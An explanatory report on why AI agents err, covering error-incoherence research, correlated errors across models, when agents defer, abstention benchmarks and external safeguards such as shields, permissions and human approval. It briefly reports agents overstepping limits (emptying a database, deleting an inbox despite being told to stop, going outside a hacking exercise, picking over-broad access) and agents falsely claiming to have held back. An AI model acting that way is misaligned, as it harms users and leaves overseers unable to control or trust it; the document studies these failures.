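The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
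- SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems and automatic tests check the result
- safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected
- an artificial task, for which the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain the pattern, though there may be other explanations. A long argument from any model can plausibly end in more different answers than a short one.

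The results on model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the larger models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to achieve it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, so averaging ten answers removes about 90% of it. Bias did not change. They note that averaging is impractical for many actions in the real world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A power company could ask for ten plans and compare them, but once an action has burned out a line, the company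 can't go back and try again.

The researchers predict from these results that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior, and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their blog post imagines an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The distracted system has stopped pursuing its goal, so this isn't quite an honest mistake, but the prediction supports the idea that AI could do serious damage without aiming to.

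### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected to both the paper's measure and its prediction. One objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as extremely coherent. Neither result fits the ordinary meaning of "incoherence", so readers who saw that it rose could easily conclude that the models had become more erratic.

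In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) later examined the measure using the original paper's code and data. They found that a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores 0.125. In the format used for the main results on model size, bias is almost zero whenever a model's most common answer is correct, so the formula counts all the remaining error as variance.

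Error-incoherence, the share of a model's errors that are random, can rise as models improve if consistent errors fall faster than random ones. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 50 wrong in the same way every time, gets 20 right eight times out of ten, and always gets the rest right. That makes 500 consistent errors and 40 random ones, so about 7% of its errors are random. A larger model gets five questions wrong in the same way every time, gets ten right eight times out of ten, and always gets the rest right. It makes half as many random errors, but they are 20 of its 70 errors, or about 29%.

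Graham and colleagues also tried four other measures of how erratic a model's answers are, including how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families.

The original measure is quite useful for the narrower purpose of deciding whether to repeat a task. If a model is right eight times out of nine on every question, a score of 1 is appropriate in one sense, because a vote among enough of its answers would remove nearly all its errors. But the score doesn't show how many errors the model makes without a vote.

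RobertM's other main objection was that the experiments couldn't support a prediction about superintelligent AI. The small models in the artificial task had high bias because they lacked ability, which shows nothing about whether a capable model would have bad goals. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. If so, much of the bias they measured was probably ordinary lack of knowledge or skill. A commenter who defended the paper replied that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would be able to pursue that goal effectively. On this view, random failures are evidence against such a system, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak.

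One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", where the conference abstract had "incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another author, replied that parts of the blog post were "sloppy", apologized, and said that the new version made clear that the measure was separate from the overall error rate. The revised post keeps its prediction but calls the results "a piece of evidence" for industrial accidents, where the original called them just evidence.

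RobertM had argued that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence stayed the same or improved. Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper itself, answering that in two of the three main settings, greater intelligence was associated with more incoherent errors. But one of those settings is the artificial task, and the other is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. People in the survey ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Their rankings are opinions, so they are weak evidence about how AI models err. The finding about longer reasoning is much better supported, and it matters more for agents that work for hours.

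### Consistent errors can be honest

Honest mistakes can appear as bias as well as variance, because a consistent error of competence counts as bias. The paper makes this easy to miss by linking consistent failures to misalignment. If a model has learned an outdated safety limit for transformers, it will give the same wrong answer every time, with no bad goal involved. The error of the grid agent with the missing maintenance record would also be almost pure bias.

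Misaligned behavior can also be random. Mythos 5 went outside its hacking exercise in some of Anthropic's replays but not in others that started from the same point. Much of this difference would count as variance in a bias-variance analysis, but Anthropic classed the behavior as misalignment. Separating bias from variance helps predict whether repetition will catch an error, but an investigator needs other evidence to tell whether the error was honest.

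### Different models often make the same errors

A company that uses models from different developers to catch consistent errors may still miss some, because those models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

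*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

Researchers often express the effect of shared errors as a number of independent judges. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, it is equivalent to

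n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

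All nine models on the panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% if errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

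In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product data for online shopping, reported correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

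| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
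| Judges of product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last column summarizes how much independent information a panel provides, but it doesn't predict the panel's accuracy. For example, the *SynthAVE* panel was still better than any of its individual judges.

For two checkers that each miss a share p of dangerous orders, the share they both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of problems and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 6% of problems. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. Adding a second checker would therefore prevent some accidents, but far fewer than a company would expect if it assumed independence.

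These studies may overstate the problem somewhat. If an answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same error. This matters more for accurate models, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". Many of Kohli's items were also ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen. All these studies tested judgments on fixed questions, so they don't show how often agents would take the same harmful action.

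Confidence isn't a reliable way to spot shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample was small, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant, but on six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Weaker models can catch things that stronger ones miss, but they also cast more wrong votes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The mixed panel did better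 on a second set of questions, about safety.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail differently. For pairs drawn from 38 models, they measured how well a compression program could shorten the two models' responses together, which depends on how many patterns the responses share. Across ten benchmarks, the most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, after a correction for chance. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing by themselves. The link with compression was fairly weak, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, so the method can help choose between checkers but can't guarantee that they fail independently.

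### When many organizations use the same model

Shared errors also affect organizations that never intended to rely on one another. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. If all 20 employers used the same model in the same way, they would turn down the same 75% of applicants.

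When AI agents share a model, the average number of accidents can stay the same while the worst case becomes far worse. Suppose 1,000 power companies use AI agents, and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error during a heat wave. If the errors are independent, about one company will fail in a typical heat wave, and the others can send crews and spare parts. The chance of ten or more failing at once is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on the same model and make exactly the same error, all 1,000 companies will fail together in one heat wave out of 1,000, and none will fail in the rest. The average is one failure per heat wave in both cases.

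Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their records, instructions and equipment would differ. A shared model also has an advantage, because a developer that learns of an error at one company can correct it for all of them. But this helps only if the error appears at one company before the others, and a heat wave could trigger it at all of them on the same afternoon.

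## Knowing when to defer in an unfamiliar situation

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the command bunker south of Moscow. He had to decide whether to confirm the attack to the Soviet leaders, who would then launch their own missiles while the American ones were still in the air. Petrov told his commanders that the alarm was false. A six-month investigation found that sunlight on clouds had set it off.

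*Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) quotes Petrov as saying in an interview that the satellites had reported the attack "with the highest degree of certainty". Petrov had no real attack to compare it with, but he knew several things that the satellites couldn't detect. According to Physics Today, he doubted the alert mainly because an American first strike would have been a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, not five missiles. He had helped design and install the command center, and he didn't fully trust the satellite technology. Ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. The article *Stanislav Petrov* adds that the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification faster than he thought it should.

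None of this made him sure. He put the chance that the attack was real at 50-50, and said he didn't want to be the one responsible for a third world war. So his decision depended on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it was. An AI agent with authority has to weigh both when it chooses whether to act or *defer*, that is, stop to ask or hand the decision to someone else.

### When asking is worth the cost

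Suppose an agent is considering an act that has a chance p of being wrong, and a wrong act would cost L. If the agent acts, it loses p × L on average. If it asks someone who knows the answer, it loses only the cost of asking, c, which includes the delay. It should therefore defer when

p × L > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c ÷ L.

An agent can tolerate a lot of doubt when an action is cheap and reversible. Say an office agent wants to archive a folder that looks unused. If it is wrong, someone has to restore the folder, which costs the company $20 of their time. Asking a colleague first costs $5. The agent should ask only if it thinks the chance of error is above 25%.

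Now say the grid agent wants to put a heavy load on an old transmission line. Burning out the line would cost $2 million, and an inspection costs $500. The threshold is now 0.025%, or one in 4,000. An agent that is 99.9% sure the line is sound should still ask for an inspection, because a 0.1% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $2,000.

The person who answers can also be wrong. If that happens with probability q, deferring is worthwhile only when

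(p − q) × L > c

An inspector who would make the wrong call as often as the agent isn't worth paying for, however high the stakes. The rule also relies on averages, which suits a utility company that can absorb the loss of a line. Someone facing a loss that nobody could recover from might reasonably want more caution than a rule based on averages would require.

### How machines learn to hold back

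The engineer C. K. Chow derived a version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine calculates how probable each character is and picks the most probable one. If that probability is too low, the machine rejects the image and leaves it for a person. Suppose a correct reading does no harm and a rejection is t times as bad as a misreading. The machine should then accept a reading only if its probability is at least 1 − t. For example, if a rejection is a tenth as bad as a misreading, the machine should accept readings that are at least 90% probable. With this *reject option*, the machine makes the fewest possible errors for a given number of rejections, provided that the probabilities are correct.

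The probabilities that modern models report are often wrong. *Selective prediction* gets around this by using confidence only to rank cases:

1. Developers train a model and choose a confidence score for its answers. The score doesn't have to be a true probability.
2. They run the model on new cases for which they know the right answers.
3. They sort these cases by confidence and find the cut-off above which the error rate is low enough for the job.
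4. In use, the model answers when its confidence is above the cut-off and passes every other case to a person.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, but only 16 of the errors are among the 800 cases where it is most confident. If it answers those 800 and defers on the rest, its error rate falls from 10% to 2%. If its confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, the 800 would contain about 80 errors, and the error rate would stay at 10%. Deferring when confidence is low therefore requires good discrimination, meaning that the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had improved less consistently than calibration in recent models.

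Unlike selective prediction, *learning to defer* takes into account how good the person is. Developers collect cases that include both the right answer and a human expert's answer, then train a model that has "defer" as an extra option. Training penalizes the model for its own error if it answers, and for the expert's error plus an added penalty for asking if it defers. The model learns to defer on cases where the expert is likely to outperform it by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

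The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an agent's forecasts of electricity demand on public holidays are right 70% of the time, and those of the company's engineers are right 60% of the time. Selective prediction might assign these forecasts to the engineers because the agent isn't very confident. Learning to defer would leave them with the agent. But learning to defer requires a record of the engineers' past decisions, which becomes less useful when the engineers change jobs or the grid changes.

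### Why confidence fails in unfamiliar cases

In practice, all three methods estimate the chance of error from cases that people have already checked. The estimate is least reliable in a situation unlike any of those cases, which may be where the agent needs it most. Petrov said he and his colleagues had built the Soviet system to rule out false alarms. Presumably nobody had tested it on that combination of sun, clouds and orbit, so the high certainty it reported was very weak evidence of an attack.

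High stakes make the problem worse because the agent has to show that its chance of error is extremely small. To justify skipping the $500 inspection, the grid agent must err less than once in 4,000 such decisions. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 comparable decisions without an error. A utility might collect that many for routine switching, but not for lines damaged by a kind of storm the region has never had before.

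Engineers can try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. In one common method, they record a model's internal activity on each training example as a list of numbers. A program then measures how far the numbers for a new input are from those of the training examples. If the distance is greater than for, say, 95% of familiar inputs, the agent stops and asks. Another method is to train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

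Such detectors can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on. Comparing several models can also fail, because models often agree on the same wrong answer. For a general-purpose agent, it is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar, since almost every email it reads is new in some way and most of that novelty is harmless.

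A dangerous case can also look completely familiar. If nobody has recorded the damage to a worn line, its file may be identical to a sound line's. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies here. It compares a situation in which one flight reservation matches a customer's name with another in which two do. If everything the agent is allowed to look up gives the same results in both situations, the agent will act without asking equally often in both, however intelligent it is. Telling it to be careful will make it ask more often, but it will ask unnecessary questions about single reservations as often as useful ones about pairs.

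### Basing caution on the stakes

If an agent's confidence can't separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones, its operators can use the stakes to decide when it must ask. They could, for instance, assume an error rate of at least one in 1,000 for any kind of decision on which they haven't tested the agent thoroughly, even if it reports being 99.99% sure. The agent then has to ask about such a decision whenever the possible loss is more than 1,000 times the cost of asking. If asking means a $500 inspection, the agent has to request one whenever the decision could lose more than $500,000.

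This would catch many honest mistakes that a confidence threshold misses, but only if somebody knows what is at stake. The agent that emptied a website's database, for example, used a command with a harmless-sounding name. Tool builders can reduce this problem by labeling the commands that destroy data, but nobody can label the dangers of a compound that doesn't exist yet.

The rule also becomes useless if it counts every conceivable disaster. Almost any act could contribute to an enormous loss through some unlikely chain of events, so the agent would ask about everything. Operators have to limit the rule to losses that could happen in some reasonably clear way, and deciding which losses qualify requires some of the judgment they were trying to avoid.

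Google DeepMind's plans combine the two approaches. Dragan and colleagues say that an AI monitor should reject an action, or flag it for review, when it is unsure whether the action is safe. This depends on the monitor's confidence, so a monitor that is wrongly confident that an action is safe will let it through. They also mention having a human check in on consequential actions, which depends on the stakes.

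### Whether agents stop in tests

Agents often fail to hold back even when the warning is visible to them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

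The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled just under 60% of pairs correctly. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were best at recognizing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at dealing with conflicting evidence. Models that completed the normal version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version.

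Contrary to the deferral rule, the models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. When the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

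Liu and colleagues count some harmless runs as failures. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent didn't take the harmful action but also didn't say that it was declining. In another 2.6%, the agent took the harmful action but claimed to have held back. This is much worse, because the user has no reason to check for damage.

Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at what makes an agent stop. They gave agents 16 kinds of request, such as canceling the flight reservation of a customer with a certain name. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and a tool for one irreversible action. Sometimes two records fit the request equally well, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second record. They ran 36 earlier models, and then three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and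 GPT-6 Astra). The table gives the share of runs in which agents took the irreversible action:

| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only one record, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One record, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | One record and a note that others might match | 79% | 3–14% |
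| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave them a count, the newest models opened the second record every time and never went ahead. The earlier models often ignored the count, although most could report it correctly when the researchers asked about it separately. Raising the reasoning effort of one earlier model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it almost never acted when there were two records.

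When the search returned one record and no warning, however, the newest models acted nearly every time. They had little reason to suspect that there were other matches, since the search tool's description suggested that it returned all of them. This is an honest mistake in DeepMind's sense, and it is the part of the problem that remained with better models.

A user's false statement can also mislead an agent. When the user falsely said that only one record matched, 18 earlier models acted in 78% of runs despite a count of two, up from 65% without that statement. A false statement about the record itself had the opposite effect. When the search result showed one file in a folder, agents were much less likely to delete the folder if the user had said it was empty than if the user had said nothing. Perhaps a specific claim about one record gives the agent something obvious to check.

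### Instructions to quit, and guessing at facts

A simple instruction can make agents more cautious. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users meant no harm, but their requests left out important details. Another language model simulated the tools and, by design, made the situations difficult. The study compared ordinary instructions with two alternatives. One allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the other required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

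On a scale from 0 to 3, merely allowing agents to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17, while telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Tasks it quit under the strict instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
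| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but the models averaged only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit, so most of their scores couldn't have fallen much. Every scenario was risky, so the experiment couldn't measure how often agents would quit ordinary tasks that they should have finished. *AgentAbstain*'s pairs are a better test of that.

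Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures a related habit using factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* considers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have given a partial one or admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

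In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports much higher rates for OpenAI's November models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A model with a rate of 59% can still answer most questions correctly. If it answers 60 out of 100 correctly, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

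How often a model guesses on factual questions may not predict how it acts. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-6 Astra was one of the three models that never went ahead in Zhao and colleagues' tests when the search revealed a second record. A model may guess freely when a wrong answer carries little penalty and still stop before an irreversible act, so choosing an agent for a power grid by its guessing rate alone would be a mistake.

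### The costs of deferring too much

Questions take up people's time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and asks about 5% of them, answering its 50 questions at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. A company with 100 such agents would need about 100 people to answer their questions, and could easily decide that the agents weren't worth having. It might then tell the agents to ask less, including about the actions that matter most.

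When tools hide information, an agent can't avoid asking some unnecessary questions. In the flight test, the newest models stopped in most runs when given a note that other records might match, even when there was only one record. A better tool can prevent this. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to the retail tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then tried a lookup that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With this lookup, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

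Delay can also cause harm. If the grid agent stops during a heat wave to wait for an engineer, a line it could have relieved may burn out. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power often use safe modes when uncertainty becomes too high. Those modes work because engineers have designed a state in which the machine can wait safely. A grid agent halfway through transferring a district from one power supply to another may have no such state, so its operators need to plan the stopping points before the transfer starts.

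An agent may also hand the decision to someone who knows less. Petrov could have passed the satellites' warning up as a confirmed attack and left the choice to the Soviet leaders. They would have had only minutes to decide, and they presumably knew much less than he did about the system's weaknesses. Learning to defer can, in principle, account for this by comparing the agent's errors with those of the people it might ask. But there was no record of how well Soviet leaders responded to false alarms of nuclear war, and there will be none for many emergencies in which an agent might need help.

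### What developers tell agents to do

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released in September 2026, puts human control ahead of finishing a task. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 onward, so it is not yet evidence of how Microsoft's models behave.

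The accidental meltdowns in Jha and colleagues' study show that the rule is aimed at a real problem. Permission to fail may also help, since it was enough to stop one model in Anthropic's replays.

Written rules don't always work, though. By its own account, the PocketOS agent broke one when it guessed. A rule against workarounds helps only if the agent notices that the task and the rules conflict, and the agent that emptied the website's database apparently faced no such conflict.

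## Safeguards that do not depend on the agent being right

An agent won't stop for a danger it doesn't notice, whatever its instructions. Safeguards outside the agent can still prevent or limit the damage. They have to work when the agent is confident and wrong, so each one relies on something other than the agent's judgment, such as a written limit, a sensor, a backup or a person.

### Shields and backup controllers

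A *shield* is a separate check that blocks an agent's action unless it falls within limits that engineers have verified as safe. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that cools Google's data centers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works:

1. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors.
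2. Neural networks predict how each possible action would affect energy use.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that would break safety limits set by the operators. It then picks the action that should use the least energy.
4. The data center's own control software checks that action against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

If the AI system breaks a limit anyway, the cooling equipment automatically goes into a neutral state. Operators can also switch to conventional rule-based control at any time. The engineers deliberately set narrow limits at first, which gave up some energy savings. Savings still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

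Aviation engineers call a similar arrangement *runtime assurance*. A monitor watches the aircraft and its main controller, which may be a pilot or an AI system, and a simple backup controller takes over when disaster is close. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio. The backup system then leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

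That system has only one job, so engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than a controller that has to fly well. They also don't have to repeat the work whenever the main controller changes. This makes the method attractive for AI, because nobody can yet verify a large neural network to commercial aviation's standard for its worst failures, which is about one per billion flight hours.

A backup controller has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. A car traveling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at rate a, needs a stopping distance of

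v² ÷ 2a

A car moving at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 meters per second every second, needs 25 meters to stop. A backup controller could leave the driver alone until the car is just over 25 meters from a wall, and then brake. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 meters per second every second, and it would need 100 meters to stop. A controller designed for dry roads would still wait until about 25 meters, and the car would hit the wall at about 17 meters per second.

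The worn transmission line is a similar case. Suppose a shield blocks any order that would push a line past its rated load. If the rating assumes that the line is sound, the shield will let through the order that burns out the worn one. A temperature sensor on the line might prevent the damage, because it can detect overheating even if no one has recorded the wear.

Shields therefore stop only harms that somebody could specify in advance, in terms a machine can measure. That is realistic for temperature or altitude, but much harder for a new compound with an unknown hazard. A laboratory could restrict its agent to compounds known to be safe, but then the agent couldn't do the research.

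### Limited permissions

Permissions restrict what an agent can do. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. An agent that can't delete files won't delete the wrong ones, even if nobody foresaw the mistake that would have led it to try. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post by Willison (2026), favors running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

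Restrictions on an agent have to be in software that the agent can't change. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program.

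People often grant more access than they mean to, as the founder of PocketOS did with a token that could delete storage. Agents can do this too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, which had to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check caught the mistake.

Some jobs require dangerous access. An agent that runs a power grid has to be able to switch lines, but its operators can limit how many it switches. If it can disconnect only two of 50 districts before an engineer resets the limit, it can't directly black out all 50 because of one mistaken belief. It could still cause a wider outage, but only if disconnecting those two districts made the failure spread.

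### Actions that people can undo

Operators can make many digital actions reversible, for instance by having the agent work on a copy or by keeping deleted files for a month. A backup helps only if the agent's mistake can't reach it and somebody has tested restoring it. PocketOS kept backups on the same volume that its agent deleted. The producers of *The Challenge Sverige* had a backup of their edited season, but it had failed.

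Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, and its agent corrupts customers' addresses, but nobody notices for 60 days. By then every backup contains the error. Restoring a database also doesn't recover a payment or remove a drug from a patient's body.

Few actions by current AI agents seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer, which suggests that many of these actions may do little damage. Still, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions.

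The figure may not apply to other kinds of work, because nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. Claude may also have misclassified some actions, since it often couldn't see the system around the agent. For example, a deletion can look reversible to anyone who assumes there is a working backup.

### Starting with low stakes

When Shah and colleagues recommend raising the stakes in stages, their model is the way developers have introduced self-driving cars.

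Progress between stages is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on California roads. They had to adjust for mileage, since a company that drives farther can have more such events even if its cars are better. After this adjustment, the rate fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but its monthly numbers varied so much that the trend could have been chance.

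Success at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes. Pan and colleagues point out that reliability evidence holds only while operating conditions stay materially the same, and that a change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate it. Self-driving cars are a favorable case for carrying evidence over, because even quiet streets have pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers. A grid agent that performs well through a mild spring has not been tested in a heat wave, when lines carry more power and operators have less time to correct it.

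Like a benchmark of a few hundred runs, a trial can also be too short to reveal rare but serious errors. Minor errors during the trial may give some warning, but people often don't notice or report errors that barely affect them.

### Human approval

A company can also require a person to approve each action, which works only if the person actually checks.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

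Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully.

Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate model that automatically reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

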